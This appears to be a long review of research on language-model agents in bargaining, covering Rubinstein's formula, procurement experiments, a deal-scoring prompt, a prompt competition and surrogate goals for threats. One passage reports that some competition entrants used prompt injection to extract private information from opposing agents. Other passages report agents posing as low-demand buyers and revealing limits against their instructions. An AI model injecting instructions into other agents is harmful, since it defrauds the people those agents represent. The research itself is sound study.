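In the bargaining game that Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982, two players divide a sum worth 1. One proposes a split, the other accepts or refuses, and after a refusal they swap roles. Each round of delay multiplies what a player eventually gets by that player's discount factor, *d*₁ or *d*₂, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient players. *Information Bargaining* (2025) states Rubinstein's result.

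Let *x* be the share player 1 keeps when proposing, and *y* the share player 2 keeps when proposing.

1. If player 2 refuses, they can keep *y* in the next round, which is worth *d*₂*y* now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly *d*₂*y* and keeps x = 1 − d₂y.
2. By the same argument, y = 1 − d₁x.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d₂(1 − d₁x), so

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

With discount factors of 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, player 1 gets 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%, by proposing first. Player 2 accepts the remaining 29% at once because the 36% it would get a round later by refusing is worth only 0.8 × 36%, or 29%, now. Player 1 would still get 64% if player 2 proposed first, so patience matters more here than the order of play. When both discount factors equal *d*, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + *d*), which is 53% at 0.9.

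### When only the buyer knows the demand

In Liang and Xu's game, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one, with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer knows their own type, but the seller initially considers both types equally likely.

An extra unit costs 30 and brings in 60 if it sells, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best quantity is therefore 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The surplus, the total gain available to both sides, is about 2,161 with high demand and 961 with low demand.

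A high-demand buyer may gain by posing as a low-demand one. Suppose the buyer proposes first and has a discount factor of 0.4, while the seller's is 0.9. If the seller knew that demand was high, the formula would give the buyer 16% of the surplus, or 338. A low-demand buyer would pay 2,010 for 40 units. A high-demand buyer could take that contract, sell all 40 units for about 2,400 and earn 390. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same buyer would earn 1,137 by being honest and only 745 by posing.

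In equilibrium, an impatient low-demand buyer orders about 38 units instead of 40 to keep a high-demand buyer from imitating it. A high-demand buyer would earn no more by copying that order than by being honest, so the seller can trust the order. An offer to buy 80 units raises the seller's belief in high demand from 50% to 100%, and an offer to buy 38 lowers it to zero. This is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that every action is a best response given the player's beliefs, and players update those beliefs from the offers they see.

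A seller who proposes first has to find out whether the buyer has high or low demand. The opening contract suits only a high-demand buyer, who accepts it, while a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer in round two. The equilibrium benchmark is therefore 1 round when the buyer opens and 1.5 on average when the seller does, or 1.25 overall. Liang and Xu took the seller-first solution from a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu and derived the buyer-first solution themselves.

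### Deals that close late

Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompts gave the payoff formulas, both discount factors and the ten-round limit, but no strategy. The figures below come from the main experiment, in which each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times.

| Tier | Agreements | Rounds | Surplus, ignoring delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
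|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

Delay reduced the available surplus by 21% to 34%, depending on the discount factors in the prompt. Liang and Xu describe this as a stress test, because a round between two models takes seconds and the real loss from waiting may be quite different.

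The opening quantities explain little of the delay. Buyers who opened asked for about the right amounts on average, 78 units with high demand and 42 with low. Sellers opened at 60.5 units, which suits neither type of buyer, but negotiations that sellers opened were no slower. Price is the likelier cause. In equilibrium, the first offer is just good enough for the other side to accept, but these agents tended to ask for more and then concede. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offers to other companies' flagship models.

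The prompt may have encouraged this haggling. Both agents received the line "the proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder", which is not true in general. In the example with an impatient buyer, the proposer gets 16% of the surplus. An agent that believes the line has a reason to refuse an offer and make the next one itself. Liang and Xu report no test without this line.

The agents also misjudged when to hide high demand. A separate language model classified each buyer's messages and private reasoning, and by its labels high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of turns. The rate was 17.8% when both sides were patient and 9.2% when the buyer was very impatient. Theory predicts the opposite pattern, since posing benefits the buyer only when the buyer is impatient.

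### Contracts that lose money

Agents were prompted not to accept a loss, but one side still took a loss in 36.2% of the agreements negotiated by GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% of those negotiated by Qwen2.5-14B. These were the only two non-reasoning models. The rate was 2.9% for the third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before answering.

In one case, a low-demand buyer offered 2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit. It would have had to sell every unit to break even, and its expected revenue was 2,161. In another, a seller offered 45 units for 900 and said this covered its costs, which were 1,350. Buyers made more of these mistakes than sellers, probably because a buyer has to estimate sales, while a seller only has to multiply the quantity by the unit cost of 30.

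The response format probably contributed to the losses, because it asked for the action, quantity and payment before the private reasoning. Wei and colleagues found that reasoning written after an answer doesn't help, and a model without built-in reasoning had no earlier chance to check its numbers. Putting the reasoning first might have prevented some of the losses, though the two models were also the oldest in the study. Liang and Xu recommend having software check the profit on every contract, which would catch these errors whatever their cause.

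### More reasoning from the same model

Comparisons between tiers can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Liang and Xu therefore also ran GPT-5.2 on the same game at three reasoning-effort settings, with 240 negotiations at each. Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before answering and is not an instruction in the prompt.

| Reasoning effort | Rounds | Surplus, ignoring delay | Surplus after delay | Buyer's share |
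|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

More reasoning led to earlier agreement, which saved about eight points of surplus. Most of this saving came from raising reasoning effort from low to medium, and the differences between medium and high were too small to be statistically reliable. At high effort, GPT-5.2 still took twice as many rounds as the benchmark.

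Contract quality hardly changed across the three reasoning-effort settings, and every negotiation ended in a deal. The buyer's share moved away from the benchmark average of 45%, but this could be chance. GPT-5.2 made no loss-making deals at medium effort, and the appendix gives no error rates for the other two settings. The test therefore can't show whether more reasoning prevents losses. Testing that would require a model that still makes loss-making deals.

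Liang and Xu suggest that flagships took the most rounds because capable agents search longer for a good contract, but extra reasoning made GPT-5.2 search less. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, captured 98.7% of the surplus before delay in only 2.45 rounds, so a good contract didn't require a long negotiation.

### Writing patience into the prompt

A discount factor in Rubinstein's model describes how much a player actually loses by waiting, but in a prompt it is an instruction. A firm can therefore tell its agent to act more or less patiently than the firm is. The agents responded to the number, but much less than they should in theory.

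| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share barely moved.

Liang and Xu then tested which discount factor a firm should put in its prompt. They fixed the firm's real discount factor at 0.9, kept the other side's at 0.9, and compared prompts that gave the firm's as 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. As sellers, all nine models did best on average with the true value. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower value, and GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more per contract with 0.7. When the firm's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9.

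The gains for buyers contradict the formula, in which a less patient player gets less. Some models may have closed more deals, or closed them sooner, when the prompt made them seem hurried. Luck also inflates the gains, because the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results.

Both agents saw both discount factors, so changing the buyer's discount factor also changed the seller's information about the buyer. A real firm writes only its own agent's prompt, but Liang and Xu did not test what happens when the other side can't see the discount factor.

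Removing discounting from the prompt lengthened negotiations from 3.39 rounds to 4.02 but did not change the surplus before delay. The discount factor seems to act partly as a simple cue to hurry.

### Differences between providers

When models played copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu call the discount factors given in the prompt the strongest influence on the split, responsible for 90% of the variation they could explain. But that was only 15% of the total variation, and their calculation left out the model's provider. The 30-point gap in the buyer's share between Qwen and OpenAI is about as large as the gap between the discount factors most and least favorable to the buyer.

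The flagships also played one another.

| Model | As buyer, against a copy | As buyer, against the other two | As seller, against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max's 91% is a misleading measure of its strength, because much of it reflects how little the same model demanded as a seller. Its buying also contributed, since a Qwen seller conceded more to a Qwen buyer than to GPT-5.2 or Gemini buyers. GPT-5.2 got better terms than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller.

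Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, although its share as a buyer was further above the equilibrium benchmark than either rival's. It earned more by departing from equilibrium, against opponents who also departed from it.

Liang and Xu say that this order persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers, but their figures for each model support this only for Qwen. Its buyers still got the most, at 67% on average, so persuasive language can't be the main reason for their large share. OpenAI's buyers rose to an average of 52%, above Google's 46%, mainly because the buyer's share rose from 40% to 64% when GPT-4o-mini negotiated with itself. Every provider's models received the same prompts, but the study can't show which part of a model's training produced its bargaining style.

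### An earlier study that found agreement with theory

Two years earlier, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) had reached a much more favorable conclusion, that Gemini 1.0 Ultra qualitatively matched bargaining theory with "very light prompting". The prompt taught no theory, but it was several hundred words long. It told the agent to explain its strategy before each message and repeated that the agent's price limit was absolute, because agents in earlier trials had treated the limit as negotiable.

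The agents bargained over a single item. In the first experiment, neither knew the other's limit. They reached a deal in 92% of conversations in which the buyer valued the item above the seller's cost, and in about 5% of those in which the seller's cost was higher. Prices were close to halfway between the two limits.

In the second experiment, each agent also knew the other's limit. With the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v*, Rubinstein's formula gives the price

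p = c + (v − c) × (1 − d_b) / (1 − d_s d_b)

where *d*_s and *d*_b are the seller's and buyer's discount factors. The prompt contained no discount factors. It described the agents either as patient or as busy and keen to close quickly. Deng and colleagues worked backward from the prices. When both agents were impatient, the seller, who moved first, took about 78% of the surplus. Setting 1/(1 + *d*) equal to 0.78 gives a discount factor of about 0.28. Patient sellers took 63%, which gives about 0.59.

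This test is easy to pass because some discount factor will fit any seller's share between 50% and 100%. The results still give some evidence for the formula, since the seller's share stayed roughly constant once the surplus was large enough, as the formula requires, and impatience increased the advantage of moving first.

But the formula also predicts agreement on the first offer, a prediction the researchers didn't test. In a sample conversation from the private-information setting, the agents agreed on the sixth offer. If they really had a discount factor of 0.59, waiting that long would have destroyed 93% of the deal's value.

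### Training models for bilateral trade

Training might help where prompting leaves agents bargaining imperfectly. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion weights. A buyer and a seller, each with a private price limit, haggle over a product for up to ten rounds. Sometimes no price suits both, and the right outcome is no deal.

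The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then trained against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. The table shows three of the results against GPT-4.1.

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus, when a deal closed | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's closed deals, when a good deal existed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
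| 8B seller's loss-making deals, when no good deal existed | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation training led the models to hold out for better terms, sometimes to the point of losing deals. Before training, the 14B seller earned about 38% of the available surplus, counting failed deals as zero. After training, it lost half of its deals, so it would have needed about 78% of the surplus in the rest to earn as much. The published shares for trained sellers never exceed 68%, which implies that it earned less than before.

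Reinforcement learning then undid most of the change because of how the researchers designed the reward. A profitable deal earned a reward equal to the model's share of the surplus, on top of points for correct formatting and consistent offers. Walking away and accepting a loss both earned no outcome reward, so the training encouraged the model to close deals without discouraging losing ones. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for losses but have not yet tested it.

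They also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five larger, untrained models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice, and then conceded faster. It took 77% of the surplus as a seller and still closed 96% of the possible deals.

### The models, the game or the yardstick?

Deng and colleagues disagree with Liang and Xu mostly because the two studies judged agents by different standards. Both found that agents usually make the deals they should and that patience shifts the terms in the predicted direction, which Deng and colleagues counted as success. Because Liang and Xu fixed the discount factors in advance, they could also calculate how far the terms should have shifted and how soon the agents should have agreed, and their agents did poorly on both.

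Liang and Xu's equilibrium formulas assume bargaining with no final round, but the prompt specified a limit of ten rounds. If both sides know the demand and have discount factors of 0.9, backward induction from round ten gives the first proposer 34%, rather than the formula's 53%, because the other side would make the last offer. The error largely cancels in their averages, since each side opened half of the negotiations. It doesn't explain the delay, because with known demand the corrected calculation still predicts agreement in round one.

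Whether delay is a mistake depends on the game. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, waiting carried no penalty within the ten rounds, so o3 lost nothing by opening high and conceding later. In Liang and Xu's game, the same tactic reduces the surplus with every refusal. Bergemann and colleagues measured shares, closed deals and losses rather than distance from an equilibrium, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding that agents settle too late.

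Differences between models matter most for loss-making contracts, which nearly disappeared with the newer models. These differences don't explain the dispute over timing, since the flagship models took longer to agree than the baseline models.

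## Price negotiation with feedback, examples and competing prompts

Liang and Xu's agents haggled for too long over supply contracts, but when agents negotiate a single price, one side often gives up nearly everything within a few messages. Researchers have tried to correct this through the prompt, for example by giving a buyer a formula for scoring possible deals. The formula mainly helped older models close more deals and newer ones get slightly better terms. In an open competition with more than 180,000 negotiations, the winning prompt made its agent reason and prepare before bargaining, but we can't tell from the competition how much the preparation contributed.

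### Selling a house for the minimum

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate with a copy of itself 100 times over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000, so they were negotiating over how to split the $10,000 in between. The researchers compared the results with records of people negotiating over the same house.

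| Negotiators | Median price, with conversation | Median price, numbers only | Seller's share of the $10,000, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |

As sellers, two of the four models typically gave up the whole $10,000, and three often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. o4-mini, the only reasoning model, did little better than the two worst.

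Shah, Agarwal and colleagues also criticise the buyers for failing to assert their interests, although the buyers' offers centred on $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and a buyer could hardly do better. The buyer prompts printed in the paper, which come from a later test, give $225,000 as the target price. If the first test used the same wording, the buyers were following instructions.

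The study's figures for "anchors" also need care. An anchor is normally an opening offer that influences the rest of the negotiation, but the researchers took theirs from a curve fitted to each side's offers,

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

where *y* is the offer in turn *x*. Since tanh runs from −1 to 1, the offers run from *d* − *b* to *d* + *b*, and the "anchor" *d* is their midpoint. Among people, *d* was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If these were opening offers, buyers would have started by offering more than sellers asked. A typical negotiation also lasted only five or six turns, which is very little data for a curve with four free parameters.

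In the later test, the prompts gave one or both sides a stronger or weaker position. A strong buyer, for instance, had other houses to choose from and was in no hurry. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions. o4-mini settled at a higher price when the buyer was strong ($235,000) than when the seller was ($226,300), the opposite of the expected effect. Of the four models, only GPT-4.1-mini moved in the expected direction, and by just $2,500. Without the description of the house and the prices of nearby homes, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini settled at $225,000 in every version.

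The researchers conclude that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but four small models are weak evidence for this. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) collected more than 80,000 games among 13 models, in which the players divided a sum, haggled over a price, or tried to sell a product whose quality only the seller knew. When people played against the models, they did either better than every model or worse than every model, depending on the game and the role. No model was best overall, and each one's results depended heavily on which model it faced.

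### Current models and the last offer

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a similar problem. A seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchanged two, four or six messages, and whoever sent the last message could only accept or refuse. Delay carried no penalty. In one condition, each agent knew only that some price would benefit both. In another, each knew the other's exact limit.

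Because the number of messages was always even, the agent who spoke first also made the last offer. When both agents know each other's limits, backward induction gives the first speaker nearly the whole surplus, as in the ultimatum game. With two messages, GPT-5.1 played almost exactly this way. Its sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they spoke first and 0.4% when they responded. When the agents didn't know each other's limits, those shares were 68.8% and 27.4%. This gives some idea of how much a seller can lose by revealing its minimum when the buyer makes the last offer.

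Longer conversations made most models' agreements more equal, but not Grok 4.7's. With six messages, its sellers took 98.7% when they spoke first and 17.4% when they responded. Erdogan and colleagues score an equal split as 1 and a 99-to-1 split as about 0.04, so Grok scores poorly on their measure. But it was one of the best players in the study by the theoretical benchmark, since the prompt told agents to maximise their own gains.

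GPT-5.1 sometimes used the last offer to ask for more. It made an offer in the fifth message in 57% of its six-message negotiations with known limits, and in about three quarters of those offers it demanded a larger share than in its previous one. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, changed its offers less sensibly. In another team's test, it offered $480 as a buyer, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and then returned to $480 and agreed.

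Loss-making deals like those in the procurement study haven't disappeared either. Claude Sonnet 5 always had its own limit in the prompt, but when it knew nothing about the other side, it tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9% of negotiations. The rate fell to 5.6% when it knew that a profitable price existed, and to zero when it knew both limits.

### A score for each possible deal

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of an opening price. When a camera's asking price dropped from $550 to $520, three Gemini buyers paid $5 to $15 less on average. Letting the buyer make the first offer lowered the price further for two of the models but raised it for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the weakest of the three.

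To make buyers less dependent on the seller's numbers, the team gave them a formula for judging a deal. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, renamed this score MERIT and tested it on more models. Their test set, AgoraBench, has nine simulated markets, including monopolies, sales by instalment and sellers with a bad reputation. The score is

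MERIT = 1.014 × CS + 0.881 × NP + 1.105 × AR

and its three parts are

CS = (limit − price) / (limit − cost)
NP = (asking price − price) / (asking price − cost)
AR = similarity between the item bought and the item wanted

The limit is the most the buyer would pay, and the cost is the seller's. Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's share of the available gain. Negotiation power (NP) measures how far the buyer brought down the seller's price. The acquisition ratio (AR) is 1 when the buyer gets exactly the item it wanted.

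The buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, so it has to guess. In one published example, a Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer saw that the seller had already come down a good deal and guessed a cost of about $400. It then considered a price of $450. Its figures imply a limit of $500 and an asking price of $550:

CS = (500 − 450) / (500 − 400) = 0.50
NP = (550 − 450) / (550 − 400) = 0.67
MERIT = 1.014 × 0.50 + 0.881 × 0.67 + 1.105 × 1 = 2.20

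In another example, the buyer guessed a cost of $350. CS is then 0.33, NP is 0.50, and the same $450 price scores only 1.88. The lower guess makes the price look worse, and the buyer decided to hint that it might walk away. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the same model wrote that it would push a little further and "feign disinterest", but it didn't estimate what the seller could accept. As in Gandhi and colleagues' Deal or No Deal prompts, the added reasoning is about something the other side hasn't revealed.

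For a single item, the score ranks deals as the price does. If the cost is $400, every $10 off the camera's price adds 0.16 to the buyer's score. The score differs from a simple profit measure when the buyer can choose between items, or between a poor deal and none. A buyer who pays the full $500 gains no money but still scores 1.40, while a failed negotiation scores zero. An agent that tries to raise its score therefore has a strong reason to close a deal.

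The researchers showed 180 online workers pairs of negotiations, asked which was better, and chose the weights that best predicted the answers. The weighted score's predictions rated 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. However, the workers were judging other people's purchases, and someone spending their own money might be less pleased with a deal at their limit.

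### More deals or better prices?

Oh and colleagues compared their prompt with two alternatives. One was ReAct, a form of chain-of-thought in which the agent writes out its reasoning before each message and action. The other, OG-Narrator, used a fixed rule to set the offers instead of letting the model choose them. The offers rose linearly from 50% to 100% of the buyer's budget, regardless of what the seller did.

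The table shows averages for six newer buyers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. The last column is the average score divided by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Market and method | Average score | Deals | Score per completed deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product, ReAct | 1.58 | 96.4% | 1.64 |
| One product, fixed schedule | 1.00 | 36.2% | 2.75 |
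| One product, MERIT prompt | 1.75 | 96.6% | 1.81 |
| Several products, ReAct | 1.54 | 92.0% | 1.68 |
| Several products, fixed schedule | 1.11 | 57.0% | 1.95 |
| Several products, MERIT prompt | 1.79 | 96.1% | 1.86 |

The MERIT prompt beat ReAct for all six models. With one product, the deal rate hardly changed, so the gain came from better terms. In the camera example, 0.17 points are worth about $10, a tenth of the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit.

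The fixed schedule got much better terms in the deals it completed, though these may have been the easier ones. It failed in most negotiations because DeepSeek sellers left early. A buyer with several other sellers to try might still prefer it, since they would lose little if one negotiation failed. Oh and colleagues say their prompt consistently beat both alternatives, but with one product the schedule scored higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.86 against 1.78) and Gemini 3 Flash (2.12 against 2.00).

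Older models gained mainly by closing more deals. Against a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller, GPT-4o-mini's deal rate for single products rose from 73.0% with ReAct to 97.1% with the MERIT prompt, but its score per deal fell from 1.57 to 1.49. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the buyer, its deal rate rose from 76.0% to 99.8%, but its score per deal rose only from 1.78 to 1.84. The 2025 paper had reported a similar result for GPT-4o-mini, whose deal rate rose by 14.4 points while its average score rose by only 0.05. Each additional deal for the right item adds at least 1.1 to that negotiation's score, so the terms of its other deals must have worsened.

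Two of the newer models were tested with built-in reasoning off and on. With one product, the MERIT prompt raised GPT-5.1's score from 1.85 to 2.03 without reasoning and from 2.00 to 2.13 with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.20 from the prompt either way, but built-in reasoning did not raise its score. Telling a reasoning model what to calculate still helped here, at least when the grading used the same calculation.

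The main weakness of the comparison is that the MERIT prompt told the buyer which score to pursue, and the researchers then used the same score to judge it against a buyer who hadn't been told. The reported prices and profits also agree with the main result. Another language model compared pairs of GPT-4o negotiations and picked the one with the better outcome for the buyer. It usually preferred negotiations with the MERIT prompt to those with ReAct, 70% to 83% of the time in most markets. This is a more independent test, though the judge wasn't human.

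Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on negotiations that people had preferred.

| Method for gpt-oss-20b | Score, one product | Score, several products | Deals, several products |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.33 | 0.99 | 65.3% |
| MERIT prompt | 1.41 | 1.41 | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.33 | 1.46 | 93.1% |

Fine-tuning made no real difference with one product but did slightly better than the prompt with several. The gain carried over to other markets and to a new opponent, even though the training negotiations all came from one type of market and involved GPT and Gemini models. A buyer who can't retrain a model could still get most of the improvement from the prompt.

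### A competition between prompts

Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of MIT and their co-authors collected many prompts in an open competition, whereas Oh and colleagues wrote one prompt and tested it on many models. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that entrants from more than 40 countries each wrote instructions for an agent, and that the agents then negotiated with one another in a round robin.

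In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that entrants first refined their prompts on the sale of a used lamp. In the February 2025 tournament, the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair negotiation involved only price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two involved several issues, so agents could create value by conceding on the ones that mattered less to them.

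The organisers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one organiser independently rated some of them as a check. A prompt can score high on both. "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to build rapport above all, but also to use everything it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. "The Art of the Deal", which called for ruthless tactics, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

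Warm prompts did better because they led to more deals. In an early analysis of the rental and job negotiations, the predicted deal rate was 57% at a warmth of 0 and 73% at a warmth of 100. Over the same range, an agent's predicted score across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, rose by about 260 points from a base of 1,200. Among completed deals alone, the score fell by about 60 points from a base of 1,800.

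Dominance had no clear link to the deal rate. Higher dominance was associated with about 40 more points per completed deal and slightly less combined value for the two sides. Both effects were small, and the two ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in points.

The ruthless agent did badly because opponents often walked away. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is rude. All the agents ran on the same model, and another model might respond less to friendly wording.

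These figures are correlations, and the prompts differed in much more than tone. "Therapist 2.0" also included instructions to open with an extreme offer, check that each counteroffer moved in the right direction, and compare every deal with the agent's best alternative. "Loser", which scored zero on both scales, only instructed its agent to be the worst negotiator possible. If people who wrote warm prompts also tended to write careful ones, that care explains some of the apparent benefit of warmth.

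The round robin allows a fair comparison of whole prompts, since the agents used the same model and faced the same opponents, but it can't isolate the effect of one part of a prompt. To measure the effect of the friendly instructions, the organisers would have to add or remove them in an otherwise unchanged prompt and run the negotiations again.

### The agent that prepared first

The same problem affects the best evidence for chain-of-thought in the competition. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to reason before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. It set out its role and goals, judged how much each issue mattered, fixed its walk-away point, and considered the other side's possible interests. It then compared several strategies and chose one.

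NegoMate reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the top 1% for creating value and the top 7% for claiming it, and opponents rated it highly. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, given the number of negotiations. But the prompt combined written reasoning, sound advice from negotiation textbooks and a safeguard that kept its preparation hidden from opponents. The organisers did not report a version without the preparation, or one with the same advice but no written reasoning, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

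The preparation may have helped partly by making the agent state its limit before the other side named a price. The sellers in the house study also knew their minimum, but treated it as something to disclose. NegoMate's result is consistent with the gains from the MERIT prompt, which also made an agent work out what a deal was worth before agreeing to it.

The safeguard was useful because some entrants wrote prompts that attacked the opposing agents instead of bargaining with them. These prompts tried to get private information from an opponent by disguising a request as an instruction. One of them was among the best at claiming value, but its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with. Its success reflects a security weakness in the shared model more than skill at bargaining.

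### A better prompt or a better model

Oh and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between changing the prompt and changing the model. With one product, the MERIT prompt raised the scores of the five older buyers by an average of 0.42 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst of them under ReAct. For the six newer buyers, the prompt added 0.17, while the gap between best and worst was 0.55. GPT-5.1 scored 1.85 with ReAct, compared with 1.39 for the open model gpt-oss-120b with the MERIT prompt.

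Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a smaller effect on retail prices. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have with equally capable ones. An agent that ignores its instructions can cost a buyer far more. In one example, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent agreed to pay $900.

Most of these negotiations were simulated, but Anthropic's Project Deal, summarised by Erdogan and colleagues, was a week-long market for real goods in December 2025. About 70 people told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how to negotiate. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the participants then exchanged the goods. The market showed that agents can complete ordinary sales for people, but comparing participants who asked for tough bargaining with those who didn't would not isolate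 the effect of that instruction. The participants also brought different goods and set different prices, much as the competition's entrants differed in more than warmth.

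## Responding to threats: a bargaining policy that a prompt failed to install

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to a harmless kind of threat exactly as they would to a harmful one. This requires more precision than price negotiation, where an agent could follow its prompt loosely and still get good terms. Prompting was much less accurate than fine-tuning or scaffolding, and it also changed the models' decisions in situations that didn't involve threats.

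### Burning money instead of buying ads

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make his business decisions. Alice, a competitor, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on ads attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice follows through, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob gives his agent so that threats target it instead of something he cares about. Here, he has the agent treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as it treats a threat to spend $100 on harming his business. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

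Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and that the ads would cost Bob $500. The agent gives in to the ad threat 60% of the time, and Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses.

| Alice's threat | Agent gives in | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 60% | 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80 | 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 500 = $320 |
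| Burning money | 60% | 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80 | 0.6 × 200 = $120 |
| Burning money | Never | −$100 | $0 |

If the agent treats the two threats equally, Alice has the same bargaining power as before, and Bob's expected loss falls by $200. If the agent never gives in to threats of burning, Alice would go back to threatening Bob with ads, so this policy only seems better for Bob. An agent that gives in to burning more than 60% of the time makes threatening Bob more profitable.

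Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gave the first published account in 2017. In Baumann's example, a person who fears death threats comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres are so rare that the new goal would hardly affect the person's other decisions. Baumann argued that the change should not make threats more attractive, which would invite extortion, or less attractive, which could provoke the threatener to retaliate against the original goal.

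Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) defines these improvements as commitments that leave every player better off no matter how they would have played the original game.

If the agent treats both threats exactly equally, Alice has no reason to threaten to burn money rather than spend it on ads. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests in its 2026 research agenda that the agent could slightly favor the harmless threat, for example by responding to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $105 on ads. Oesterheld and colleagues tested exactly equal treatment, partly because they expected it to be harder to achieve.

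For this goal, the correct response to the burning threat is whatever the same model would have done about the ads, including how often it would have given in. Bob doesn't need to know whether giving in is an equilibrium, what a person would do, or which response has the highest payoff, which were the three standards in the opening section.

### 101 scenarios and four methods

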